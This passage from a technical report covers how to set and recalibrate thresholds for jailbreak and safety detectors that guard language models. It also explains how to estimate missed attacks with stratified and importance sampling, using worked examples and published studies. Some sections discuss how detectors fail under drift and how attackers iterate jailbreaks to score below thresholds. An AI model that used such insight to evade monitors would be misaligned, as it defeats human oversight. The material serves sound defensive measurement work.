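Thresholds can also turn out stricter than intended. Cunningham and colleagues set a target of 0.1% on WildChat for the systems discussed in the previous section. Their refusal rates in production were lower, at 0.073% for the rebuild of the earlier design and 0.038% for a detector that reads the response together with the prompt.

A two-stage version refused 0.036%, but this is less informative because the researchers applied the 0.1% target only to the second stage running on its own. In the full system, the second stage could refuse only exchanges that the first stage passed on to it, so the combined rate could have been below 0.1% even on WildChat.

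The direction of the error presumably depends on which source contains more inputs that resemble attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues moved from tidy instructions to real users' prompts, and the FPR rose. Anthropic moved from WildChat, a public collection of chats, to its own traffic, which probably had a smaller share of suspicious requests. Anthropic's figures are flag rates, which also count real attacks, so part of the difference may come from WildChat containing more attempts to obtain dangerous information.

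A false-positive rate lower than planned means the threshold is higher than it needs to be. If 0.1% was acceptable, Anthropic could have lowered the threshold and caught more attacks. A simple correction factor would not have given the right threshold. Two detectors with the same WildChat target had production rates that differed by a factor of almost two, although they also guarded different models and ran at different times.

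### Unfamiliar benign inputs

Some detectors learn only what benign inputs look like and flag whatever looks different. They need no examples of attacks, which is useful when attacks keep changing, but they also flag new kinds of benign input.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested a detector of this type, JailDAM, on models that accept images as well as text. JailDAM's precision fell from 0.949 in its original test to 0.569 when the researchers added unfamiliar benign data, such as questions about medical images. Recall barely changed. Some of the drop in precision may come from a larger share of benign inputs in the test, which lowers precision even if the FPR is constant. But AUROC, which does not depend on that share, also fell, from 0.913 to 0.706, so JailDAM was worse at telling the new benign inputs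 from attacks.

The researchers then tested a version of JailDAM that had examples of attacks to compare with the benign ones. On a harder mixed benchmark, this raised recall from 70.6% to 93.4%, but the FPR fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure for a guardrail on AI agents that works by comparing texts. The guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies in the calibration set for either of two models. On new task templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. By the rule of three, zero flags in 192 replies puts the FPR below about 1.6%, but only for replies like those in the calibration set. The templates and formats changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

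If a threshold fails on new traffic, an operator may be able to keep the detector and set a new threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026), which looks for hidden triggers planted in a model during training, found that its scores on clean inputs shifted between chat, mathematics, code and summarisation. On average, triggered inputs still scored differently from clean ones in each type of task, but no single threshold suited all four.

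### When the guarded model changes

The FPR can also change even if users keep sending the same prompts. Many detectors read a language model's internal signals, which change when the developer updates the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a detector and its threshold fixed while they replaced the underlying model. In 18 comparisons with a target FPR of 1%, the FPR at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven.

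In the worst case, replacing a Mistral base model with its instruction-tuned version raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12%. Detection of harmful prompts also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The update raised the scores of benign and harmful prompts together, so their order hardly changed but many more of both exceeded the old threshold.

Another Mistral update had the opposite effect. The FPR fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value and detection dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. An operator who checked only AUROC, or who waited for users to complain, would have missed the drop in detection.

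A better check is to keep the benign calibration prompts, score them again after each update, and count how many exceed the threshold. This needs no new labels, and if the count doesn't match the target rate, the same scores can be used to set a new threshold. When Shire and Kim reset thresholds this way with 1,000 stored prompts, the average FPR returned to within a few per cent of its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study.

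### Recalibrating on recent traffic

An operator can use stored prompts to correct a threshold for a change in the model, but needs recent traffic to see how users have changed. The operator also has to assume that the next period's benign inputs will resemble that traffic, which can stop being true as soon as the day after calibration.

Recent traffic also contains attacks. Suppose an operator wants an FPR of 0.1%, takes a million recent prompts without labelling them, and sets the threshold at the 1,000th-highest score. This fixes the flag rate at 0.1%. If 700 of the highest-scoring 1,000 prompts are attacks, the FPR is only 0.03%.

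The error grows when attacks become more common. If the next million prompts include 3,000 attacks and the operator recalibrates in the same way, the threshold rises and the detector can flag at most 1,000 of the attacks, so the FNR is at least two-thirds.

The operator can avoid this by labelling the highest-scoring prompts and removing the attacks. In the first section's example of a million prompts, a detector with an FPR of 0.1% flagged 999 benign prompts and 900 attacks, so the operator would have to label about 1,900 prompts. Labelling a random sample of the top few thousand would take less work but give a less precise threshold. With either method, attacks that reviewers mistake for benign prompts raise the threshold.

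Berlin recalibrates at every release and converts the raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 means an FPR of 0.1%, so customers can keep their settings when the detector changes. In his test, the FPR on held-out data was within a relative 2.3% of its target, for targets from 0.1% to 10%. But the data were card transactions from a single collection, which he split at random, so the calibration and test inputs were exchangeable. The test confirms the arithmetic but does not measure how long a threshold keeps its FPR when traffic changes. Cisco presents the method as a supplement to fresh benign data and monitoring.

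### Weighting an old calibration set

If the mix of benign inputs has changed but each kind of input still gets the same scores, the operator can reuse the calibration set by giving each example an importance weight. The weight is the share of that kind of input in live traffic divided by its share in the calibration set.

Suppose a calibration set has 900 general questions and 100 questions about code, and the threshold flags 27 of the general questions and 23 of the code questions. The FPR is 5%. If code then grows to half of benign traffic, the FPR becomes the average of 3% and 23%, which is 13%. To match the new traffic, the operator can weight each general question by 0.56 and each code question by 5. They might then find that a higher threshold, which flags 9 examples from each group, brings the weighted FPR back to 5%.

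That threshold depends heavily on nine questions about code. Weighting reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 360. If the calibration set had contained no questions about code, weighting could not have corrected for their absence.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) developed the general version of this method, in which the weights can depend on any feature of the input. If the weights are unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones can estimate them, without labels for either. The paper demonstrated this on an example with few features. The estimation can fail with the thousands of numbers that language models use to represent a prompt.

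*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this weighting on four safety classifiers. For three of them, the program separated old inputs from new ones perfectly and gave every old input the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no weighting. The output gave no sign of this failure. Reducing the representation to 32 numbers helped on the one type of change where Leong repeated the measurement. However, most of the new inputs were harmful prompts, so the tests are weak evidence about changes in benign traffic.

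Weighting also has no effect when only the guarded model has changed. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines a case in which the questions are the same at calibration and in use, but the model's answers differ. Every weight is then exactly 1, and the operator has to score the calibration inputs again.

### Separate thresholds by product or language

The overall FPR can be on target while the FPR for some users is much higher. If 95% of benign prompts are in English, with an FPR of 0.05%, and the other 5% are in a second language, with an FPR of 1.05%, the overall FPR is 0.1%. Speakers of the second language would get false alarms 21 times as often.

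The operator can instead calibrate a separate threshold for each language or product. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* describes this method for groups in general. If every group has an FPR of 0.1%, the overall FPR is also 0.1%, whatever the mix of groups. The method assumes that the operator knows a prompt's group when it arrives and that each group's benign traffic stays stable. If a coding assistant gains a new kind of customer, its threshold still needs recalibrating.

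Each group also needs its own calibration set. For a target FPR of 0.1% with 95% confidence, ten languages would require at least 30,000 benign prompts in total, and many more to avoid overly strict thresholds. Even with equal FPRs, the detector may miss more attacks in some languages than in others, because a language whose benign prompts tend to score high needs a higher threshold.

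## Estimating missed attacks with stratified samples

An operator can set a threshold using benign prompts alone, but to estimate the FNR, reviewers have to find some of the missed attacks among the millions of inputs that the detector passed. Stratified sampling, which means sampling different parts of the traffic at different rates, greatly reduces the work of finding them, but the range of possible FNRs usually remains wide.

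### Why labels on flagged inputs are not enough

In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the detector flagged 5,000. Reviewers labelled 1,000 of those and found 400 attacks, so the detector caught about 2,000 attacks in total. If it missed another 100, its FNR is 5%, and if it missed another 20,000, its FNR is 91%. The 1,000 labels would be the same in both cases, because reviewers labelled only exchanges that the detector had flagged.

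Medical researchers call a version of this problem partial verification bias. Doctors may give the definitive test for a disease only to patients whose first test was positive, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this leads to overestimates of the first test's sensitivity (the medical term for the TPR). Statistical corrections exist, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* finds them inadequate when the data contain few false negatives. In one example, the verified sample included only 97 of 6,745 people with negative tests. The paper suggests planning ahead to verify a random sample of people with negative tests, large enough to include an adequate number of false negatives.

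The same bias can affect company statistics. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The denominator includes only removed content, so the figure leaves out hate speech that nobody found and is not a TPR. Facebook acknowledges that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and prefers to track how much hate speech users still see.

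### What a random sample would find

The simplest remedy is to label a random sample of all traffic. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but the sample would contain very few attacks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem with programs that scan AI agents' transcripts for rule violations.

Suppose the 10 million exchanges contain 2,950 attacks, of which the detector caught 2,000 and missed 950. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain about three attacks on average, and would have a 39% chance of containing no missed attacks. If it contained two caught attacks and one missed attack, the estimated FNR would be 33%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.8% to 91%. To estimate the FNR to within five percentage points, reviewers would need a sample with about 330 attacks, which would require labeling more than a million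 exchanges.

### Sampling by detector score

The detector's scores offer a better way to spend the 10,000 labels. Even when an attack falls below the threshold, it will often score higher than ordinary traffic. The operator can divide the exchanges into strata by score, draw a random sample from each, and estimate

attacks in a stratum = size of stratum × share of attacks in its sample

The estimated number of missed attacks is the sum over the unflagged strata, and

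FNR = missed attacks / (caught attacks + missed attacks)

In the example, the operator keeps the 1,000 labels on flagged exchanges and divides the unflagged traffic into 95,000 near misses, which scored just below the threshold, and 9.9 million exchanges with low scores.

| Stratum | Exchanges | Labels | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
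| Near misses | 95,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 950 |
| Low scores | 9,900,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated FNR is 950 / 2,950, or 32%. The operator needs to scale up each stratum separately because a labelled attack in the flagged sample represents five exchanges, while one in the near-miss sample represents 47.5. Pooling the labels would give every labelled attack the same weight, and the estimated FNR would be 20 / 420, or 5%.

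The strata can come from any classifier, including a poor one. People assign the labels, and the operator knows how many exchanges each stratum contains, so a poor classifier makes the estimated number of attacks less precise without biasing it. The estimated FNR is a ratio of two estimates, so it can be somewhat biased in small samples. An operator can also vary the sampling rate without strata by giving each input its own probability of selection.

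### The standard error can be misleading

For a stratum of N exchanges with n labels, of which a share p are attacks, the variance of the estimated number of attacks is

variance = N² × p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N)

The last factor accounts for the part of the stratum that reviewers have already read. In the example, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 69 attacks for the flagged stratum and 209 for the near misses.

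To get from these to the standard error of the FNR, consider how a small change in either total affects the ratio. Each additional missed attack raises the FNR by about caught / (caught + missed)². Each additional caught attack lowers it by about missed / (caught + missed)². The samples are independent, so the two contributions to the variance add up:

standard error of FNR = √(caught² × variance of missed + missed² × variance of caught) / (caught + missed)²

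This gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points and an approximate 95% interval from 23% to 42%. Nearly all of the calculated error comes from the near misses.

That interval is far too narrow. Reviewers found no attacks in the low-score stratum, so the formula uses p = 0 and gives the stratum zero variance, even though reviewers read fewer than one in 1,400 of its exchanges. By the rule of three, the stratum could still hold about 4,240 attacks at the 95% bound. Adding those to the 950 near misses would make the FNR 72%.

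Finding one attack among the 7,000 labels would also change the result greatly. It would represent 1,414 attacks in the stratum, raising the estimated FNR from 32% to 54% and its standard error from 5 to 15 points. One benign exchange wrongly labelled as an attack would have the same effect. If the stratum really held 1,414 attacks, there would still be a 37% chance of finding none.

So most of the uncertainty comes from the low-score stratum because it is so large, even though it adds nothing to the estimate or the calculated standard error. An attack rate of one in 10,000 would be negligible in the flagged stratum, but among the 9.9 million exchanges in the low-score stratum it would mean 990 missed attacks, more than the estimated number of near misses.

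Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and need to know what share of the relevant ones they found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that a small sample of the documents the search did not retrieve may contain nothing relevant and make the search look perfect. This gives people who evaluate their own searches an incentive to take smaller samples. A company that tests its own detector has the same incentive, which is a good reason to require a confidence interval along with the estimated FNR.

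Webber's recommended interval allows for attacks in a stratum even when the sample contains none. The method starts with a weak assumption about how common attacks are in each stratum, updates it with the sample, and draws thousands of sets of plausible totals. Each set gives one value of recall, and the interval covers the middle 95% of those values. In simulations of large collections with few relevant documents, this method's intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time on average, compared with 86% for the textbook intervals.

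The two intervals can differ a lot on real data. In a 2009 evaluation of legal searches, one team had an estimated recall of 86.5% on one topic. The textbook interval was 83% to 90%, and Webber's was 62% to 88%. For another topic, the textbook method gave an upper limit of 107%. Applied to the exchanges here, Webber's method gives an interval of about 27% to 69% for the FNR. This describes the evidence much better than 23% to 42%, and it shows that the FNR is still very uncertain after 10,000 labels.

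### How to divide the labels

The allocation that minimises the variance of an estimated total is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to

N × √(p(1 − p))

Larger strata get more labels, and so do strata where p is closer to 50%, because labels there are harder to predict. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) derives the same principle for a broader class of estimates.

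Because the FNR is a ratio, the operator adjusts the rule slightly by multiplying the flagged stratum's value by the number of missed attacks, and each unflagged stratum's value by the number of caught attacks. These factors come from the standard-error formula above.

But the rule depends on the attack rates the operator is trying to estimate. This table shows the best way to divide 10,000 labels among the strata for three possible numbers of attacks in the low-score stratum, using the estimates above for the other two.

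| Attacks in low-score stratum | Labels for flagged | Labels for near misses | Labels for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,096 | 8,904 | 0 |
| 99 | 306 | 2,248 | 7,446 |
| 4,240 | 288 | 428 | 9,284 |

If the operator assumes that the low-score stratum has no attacks, the rule assigns it no labels, and the operator never tests the assumption. Even one attack per 100,000 exchanges in that stratum would justify giving it about three-quarters of the labels. The split of 1,000, 2,000 and 7,000 in the example is therefore reasonable. It gives flagged exchanges more labels than estimating the FNR requires, but the extra labels help estimate the FPR.

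Webber found that putting 20% of the labels in the retrieved part of a collection and 80% in the rest gave nearly the narrowest intervals for recall in a range of cases. This split is a sensible starting point when the operator knows little about the attack rates, but it makes the estimate of precision less accurate.

Here, 10,000 labels would not settle the question, however they were divided among the strata. Even if reviewers used all 10,000 on low-score exchanges and found no attacks, that stratum could still contain about 2,970. If they labeled 70,000 and found none, the upper bound would fall to about 424, and the FNR could be at most about 41% if the other estimates were exact.

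Meta has a similar problem when it measures how often users see prohibited content on Facebook and Instagram. For rare violations, it often finds too few examples for a precise estimate and publishes only an upper limit, such as "no more than 4 views in 10,000". An operator could likewise report an upper limit on missed attacks in the low-score stratum.

### Dividing the low-score stratum

The operator can also use other information to pick out suspicious exchanges among those with low scores. The best source is a second detector that makes different mistakes, such as one that scores responses if the first scores only prompts. It does not need a low FPR, because the operator uses its flags only to choose which exchanges reviewers read.

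Suppose a second detector flags 50,000 of the 9.9 million low-score exchanges. The operator moves 2,000 of the 7,000 labels to those exchanges, and reviewers find 20 attacks, which implies about 500 attacks among the 50,000. The estimated FNR rises from 32% to 42%. The original sample of 7,000 would have had a 70% chance of missing all 500.

The other 9.85 million exchanges now have only 5,000 labels. If reviewers again find no attacks among those 5,000, the full group could still contain about 5,900 attacks, and the highest plausible FNR rises from 72% to 79%. The second detector helps find missed attacks, but it does not show that the remaining exchanges are safe. Only more labels, or an assumption about the attacks that both detectors miss, can lower the 79% bound.

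One such assumption is that the two detectors miss attacks independently. Under this assumption, the first detector's TPR is the same on attacks the second catches as on all attacks, so the operator can estimate it without sampling the large stratum. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by capturing and marking some animals and counting how many appear in a second capture.

Suppose the labelled samples indicate that the second detector catches 2,400 attacks, including 1,600 of the 2,000 that the first caught. The first detector's estimated TPR is then 1,600 / 2,400, or 67%, and its FNR is 33%. But the stratified samples already give an FNR of 42%, even without counting any attacks in the remaining 9.85 million exchanges. Comparing the detectors this way underestimates the FNR because they tend to catch the same attacks.

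Webber calls the independence assumption unrealistic for document searches. It seems even less realistic for jailbreak detectors, which often learn from the same public collections of attacks. Attacks that neither detector recognises do not appear in the overlap. The comparison is therefore better evidence of a high FNR than of a low one.

User reports are a weaker way to divide the traffic. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing company Pinterest measures prohibited content. They note that people often don't report harm and some don't report content they were looking for. Confirmed reports were only weakly correlated with the amount of prohibited content that users saw.

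This is a bigger problem for jailbreaks, because the person who receives the harmful response is usually the attacker. Reports are more likely to come from people who see the response later, or from researchers who find a jailbreak and disclose it. An operator should put reported exchanges in their own stratum and label all of them if there are few. The operator should not assume that an exchange is more likely to be benign because nobody reported it.

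Strata can also be based on context. Meta samples more heavily from the parts of its services where users are more likely to see violations. A chatbot operator could put new accounts, or previously flagged accounts, in separate strata. The operator has to choose the strata before seeing the labels. Drawing a boundary around the attacks found in the sample would make them appear to come from a small stratum, which would lower the estimated FNR.

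### Recall reporting under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated content moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) argues that platforms should interpret these indicators as precision and recall, where recall is the share of violating content that a filter catches. The paper also tests whether stratified sampling would make recall affordable to estimate.

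They first simulated a filter on CivilComments, a collection of news-site comments that people had already labeled for toxicity. The filter removed any comment that contained one of ten keywords. About 5.9% of the 1.7 million comments were toxic, and the filter caught a third of those. Its accuracy, meaning the share of all comments it classified correctly, was still almost 95%, because most comments were harmless and the filter left them alone. A platform could therefore meet a requirement to report accuracy without revealing that its filter missed two-thirds of toxic comments.

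Of the comments that the filter left up, 4.1% were toxic. (Wei and colleagues call this share the false negative rate, but the FNR as defined in this report is 67%.) They trained a separate classifier to score the comments and divided them into eight strata of equal size. They labelled 50 comments from each stratum as a pilot and used the results to approximate Neyman allocation for the remaining labels. The table shows how many labels they needed to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value, which puts the recall between 28.9% and 37.9%.

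| Sampling method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,247 |
| Strata from a simple model based on single words | About 1,242 |
| Strata from a fine-tuned language model | About 940 |
| Same language model, with ideal strata and allocation | 353 |

The saving in the last row can't be achieved in practice, because choosing the ideal strata requires a label for every comment. The 58% saving in the third row is realistic. Using more strata can waste labels, because each stratum needs its own pilot. Extra strata did not help when the researchers made toxicity rarer by defining it more strictly.

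Wei and colleagues added one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each pilot so that a stratum where the pilot found no attacks would still receive more labels. In the example of 10 million exchanges, a pilot of 50 low-score exchanges would almost certainly contain no attacks. With the imaginary positive, the estimated attack rate would be about 2%, and the rule would send nearly all the remaining labels to that stratum. This is safer than sending none, but the allocation would depend more on the imaginary attack than on what the reviewers found.

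The researchers then applied the method to personal attacks in December 2022 comments from six Reddit forums. They labelled 400 visible comments per forum to estimate how many personal attacks remained, and compared that estimate with the number of removed comments. They had no complete record of the removed comments, so they counted every one as a correctly removed personal attack. The recall figures are therefore upper bounds, apart from sampling error.

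| Forum | Personal attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Upper bound on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The figure for r/legaladvice is probably much too high, since its moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. The low figures for four of the forums are still informative, because the true recall is likely even lower. The figures cover moderation by both people and programs, whereas the Act's requirement concerns automated systems.

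The published confidence intervals for these estimates look too narrow. For r/legaladvice, 1.50% of 400 labels is six personal attacks, but the published interval for the share is 1.25% to 1.75%. The same table lists 5,027 as the number of labels needed to estimate that share to within 20%. Even if all six attacks came from one stratum, which would give the smallest possible standard error, the interval would be about 0.4% to 2.6%. The corresponding range for the upper bound on recall is 74% to 95%, instead of the published 81% to 86%.

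The study's estimates of how many labels stratified sampling saves do not depend on those intervals being right. For the six forums, stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. This saving is smaller than in the simulation, but the researchers had trained the scoring classifier on comments from a different forum. Labelling 600 comments took about an hour, so an annual estimate of recall seems affordable for a company of Reddit's size.

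The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* has since set a common format for the Act's reports. Platforms had to start collecting data for it on 1 July 2025, and the first reports were due at the beginning of 2026. The draft that Wei and colleagues examined required an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate" but did not specify precision or recall.

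### Why jailbreaks are harder to count

Toxic comments are far more common than jailbreaks in the examples here. A random sample of 2,247 comments that passed the CivilComments filter would contain about 92 toxic ones. The same number of random exchanges from the 10 million would have about a one-in-five chance of containing any of the 950 missed near misses. In most of the Reddit forums, the researchers found a dozen or more personal attacks with 400 labels, so they did not have to base an estimate on a huge stratum where they had found none.

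Attackers also respond to the detector. Some people misspell insults to get past a filter, but most toxic comments are written without repeated testing. A person who writes jailbreaks may try many versions and share the one that works. The attacks that reach the model then disproportionately have low scores, and stratifying by score works worst for those attacks.

How much worse depends on how far below the threshold the attacks score. Sampling a near-miss stratum would find many attacks like the suffixes Tehabsim and colleagues tested, which scored just below the threshold. Attacks from another family might score no higher than ordinary requests and so be spread through the low-score stratum. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that a detector can cover some attack families inadequately, and an attacker who finds such a family can keep using it.

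Reuse also makes sampling harder because it can concentrate attacks in a short period. If a new jailbreak spreads through a forum over one weekend, thousands of similar attacks may arrive within two days. Even a large sample from the preceding week would contain none of them. Reviewers therefore need to sample exchanges from the whole period that the FNR is meant to cover. They should also count the distinct jailbreaks and users among the attacks they find, since attacks from one user, like false positives from one user, are not independent.

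## Choosing prompts to label by importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each exchange its own chance of selection, based on how likely it is to be an attack and how much it would affect the estimate, whereas stratified sampling gives every exchange in a score band the same chance. In published tests, importance sampling sometimes cut the number of labels needed about tenfold. The reduction depends on how well a model predicts which exchanges are attacks, and attackers can make those predictions wrong.

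### Weighting by inverse probability

Suppose the operator draws exchanges one at a time, and each draw selects exchange x with probability q(x). These probabilities add up to 1 over all the exchanges. A reviewer labels each drawn exchange, with y(x) = 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign exchange. After n draws,

estimated number of attacks = (1/n) × sum over draws of y(x) / q(x)

Dividing by q(x) corrects for the unequal chances. An exchange with half the usual chance of selection turns up half as often, and counts double when it does. To see that the estimate is right on average, multiply what each exchange would contribute by the probability of drawing it:

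sum over all exchanges of q(x) × y(x) / q(x) = sum of y(x) = number of attacks

The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the operator chose them badly, as long as q(x) is above zero for every possible attack. An attack with q(x) = 0 can never enter the sample, so the estimate will be too low no matter how many labels the operator collects.

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Recall (R) is the weighted number of caught attacks divided by the weighted number of all attacks. Like the stratified estimate of the FNR, this ratio has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

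Drawing this way can select the same exchange twice. Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, propose Poisson sampling instead, in which each exchange enters the sample independently with its own probability, and each label has a weight of one divided by that probability. They show that it has a lower expected error than importance sampling. An operator can also set the probability to 1 for every exchange that a user reported and still weight the rest correctly. However, the operator doesn't know in advance exactly how many labels the sample will need.

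### The best probabilities for estimating recall

Any positive probabilities give an unbiased total, but some give a much smaller standard error for recall. Let A be the true number of attacks. If the estimated totals are close to the true ones, then

estimated R − R ≈ (estimated caught attacks − R × estimated attacks) / A

This approximation is the delta method, which replaces a curved formula with a straight line near the true value. Each draw contributes y(x) × (flag(x) − R) / q(x) to the bracket, where flag(x) is 1 if the detector flagged the exchange and 0 if it did not. These contributions average zero, because the number of caught attacks is R × A. The variance of each one is therefore its average square. The operator doesn't know y(x) before labelling, so p(x), the chance that x is an attack, takes its place:

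variance of estimated R ≈ 1/(n × A²) × sum over all exchanges of p(x) × (flag(x) − R)² / q(x)

Raising q(x) for one exchange means lowering it for another. The variance is smallest when no such transfer would help, which happens when p(x) × (flag(x) − R)² / q(x)² is the same for every exchange. Taking square roots gives the best choice:

q(x) ∝ |flag(x) − R| × √p(x)

The first factor measures how much an attack would change the estimate. It is 1 − R for flagged exchanges and R for unflagged ones. If the detector catches 90% of attacks, one more missed attack changes the recall nine times as much as one more caught attack, so an unflagged exchange should have nine times the sampling probability of a flagged one with the same p(x).

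The second factor increases with the probability p(x) that an exchange is an attack, but only as its square root. In the example of 10 million exchanges, the estimated recall was 68%, and attacks made up 40% of flagged exchanges and 1% of near misses. A flagged exchange is therefore 40 times as likely to be an attack as a near miss, yet the formula makes it only three times as likely to be labeled. Sampling in proportion to p(x) would leave so few labels for exchanges unlikely to be attacks that any attack found among them would have a very large weight.

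Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, calculate how many labels the best sampling probabilities could save. With random sampling, the variance of the estimated recall is R(1 − R) / (n × prevalence). If p(x) were exactly 1 for every attack and 0 for everything else, the variance would be 4R²(1 − R)² / n, which does not depend on prevalence. The operator in the example would then need about 290 labels, instead of more than a million, to estimate recall to within five percentage points. But an operator with such a p(x) would already know which exchanges were attacks and would not need labels. In practice p(x) is a guess, so some of this saving may be lost.

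### When the model is confidently wrong

The estimate of p(x) usually comes from the detector's own score or from another classifier. Such models can perform poorly when positives are rare. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) trained four language models to recognise duplicate questions, using data in which duplicates were common. On similar data, the models had F1 scores (an average of precision and recall) of 73% to 80%. When only about one pair in 190,000 was a duplicate, none had a precision above 3.5%, even at a threshold that caught just 20% of duplicates.

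Those models gave high scores to unrelated questions. A sampler that made the same mistake would waste labels on benign exchanges. Giving real attacks a very low p(x) is a worse mistake, and it can happen because detectors can be confident that the attacks they miss are benign.

Suppose a model correctly estimates the chance of an attack for flagged exchanges and near misses, but puts it at one in a billion for each of the 9.9 million low-score exchanges. With R at 68%, the formula would assign about 1,327 of 10,000 labels to flagged exchanges, 8,396 to near misses and only 277 to low-score exchanges. If one in 10,000 low-score exchanges is actually an attack, there are 990 more missed attacks and the true FNR is 49%.

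About 97% of samples would contain none of those 990 attacks. The operator would estimate an FNR of about 32% with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, and report an interval of roughly 27% to 37%. This design would look nearly twice as precise as the stratified sample in the previous section, which had a calculated standard error of 4.9 points with the same number of labels, even though the stratified design is better.

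In the other 3% of samples, reviewers would find a low-score attack. It would represent about 35,800 attacks, and the estimated FNR would be about 95%. The estimated number of attacks is correct when averaged over all possible samples, but almost no single sample would give an FNR near 49%.

Yilmaz and colleagues mention an extreme form of this false confidence, in which a sample contains no true positives and their estimated error can be zero. They add a tiny constant to avoid this, but the operator still can't tell from it how many attacks the sample missed.

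### Mixing in uniform sampling

A common remedy is to draw some of the labels uniformly from all N exchanges. If ε is the uniform share,

mixed q(x) = (1 − ε) × q(x) + ε / N

If a share ε of the draws is uniform over all N exchanges, every exchange has a probability of at least ε/N on each draw, so a label's weight is at most 1/ε times its weight in a simple random sample. In a simple random sample of 10,000 exchanges from 10 million, each labelled attack represents 1,000 attacks. With a uniform share of 10%, it can represent at most 10,000, however wrong the model is.

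If the model was right, the mixture raises the variance by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε). Even if the model was badly wrong, the variance is at most 1/ε times that of random sampling with the same number of labels.

This table applies the mixture to the example with 990 hidden attacks. The last column gives the standard error the operator would calculate after finding none of them.

| Uniform share (ε) | Labels for low scores | Attacks represented by one low-score find | Chance of finding at least one | Calculated standard error |
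|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 277 | 35,800 | 3% | 2.6 points |
| 10% | 1,239 | 7,990 | 12% | 2.7 points |
| 30% | 3,164 | 3,130 | 27% | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 5,088 | 1,950 | 40% | 3.6 points |

Sampling some prompts uniformly is a useful safeguard here, and even if half are sampled this way, the calculated standard error rises by only one percentage point. But 60% of samples drawn with this mix would still contain no low-score attacks, so the operator also needs an upper limit on the number of such attacks. If 5,088 labels include none, the rule of three puts that limit at about 5,800, and the FNR could be as high as 77%.

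Marchant and Rubinstein suggest the same mixture for a different purpose. An operator who chooses prompts to label in order to estimate one measure may later want to estimate another, and uniform draws make the sample less specialised for the first measure.

Yilmaz and colleagues adjust the model's probabilities instead. They replace each p(x) with 0.9 × p(x) + 0.1 × 0.5, so that no exchange is assigned less than a 5% chance of being an attack. This worked well in their tests, but it doesn't suit very rare attacks. In the example, with R kept at 68%, the operator would treat the low-score group as if it held half a million attacks and give it about 99% of the labels, which is almost the same as random sampling.

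### Updating the probabilities as labels arrive

Adaptive importance sampling corrects the model during labelling. Marchant and Rubinstein's version works as follows:

1. Estimate p(x) from the detector's scores, make a first guess at R, and calculate q(x).
2. Draw a small batch of exchanges, recording the value of q(x) for each.
3. Have reviewers label the batch.
4. Use all the labels so far to update p(x) and R, and recalculate q(x) for the next batch.
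5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then calculate recall from all the batches, with each label weighted by the q(x) that applied when the operator drew it.

The last step keeps the estimated totals unbiased. Earlier labels influence the next batch's probabilities, but the operator fixes those probabilities before drawing the batch, so they still cancel in the expected total. Smaller batches let the operator update the model sooner but give reviewers less work to do in parallel.

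To update p(x), Marchant and Rubinstein divide the inputs into 256 score bands and arrange the bands in a tree. Finding an attack in one band raises the estimated attack rate in that band and, to a lesser extent, in its neighbours. A few labels can therefore improve the estimates for many bands, provided that inputs with similar scores have similar chances of being attacks.

They tested the method on seven datasets of 20,000 to 676,267 inputs, including card fraud, insurance claims and product listings from different shops that might describe the same item. In the most unbalanced dataset, about one input in 3,400 was positive, which is almost exactly the share of attacks in the example of 10 million exchanges. They mainly estimated a classifier's F1 score, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

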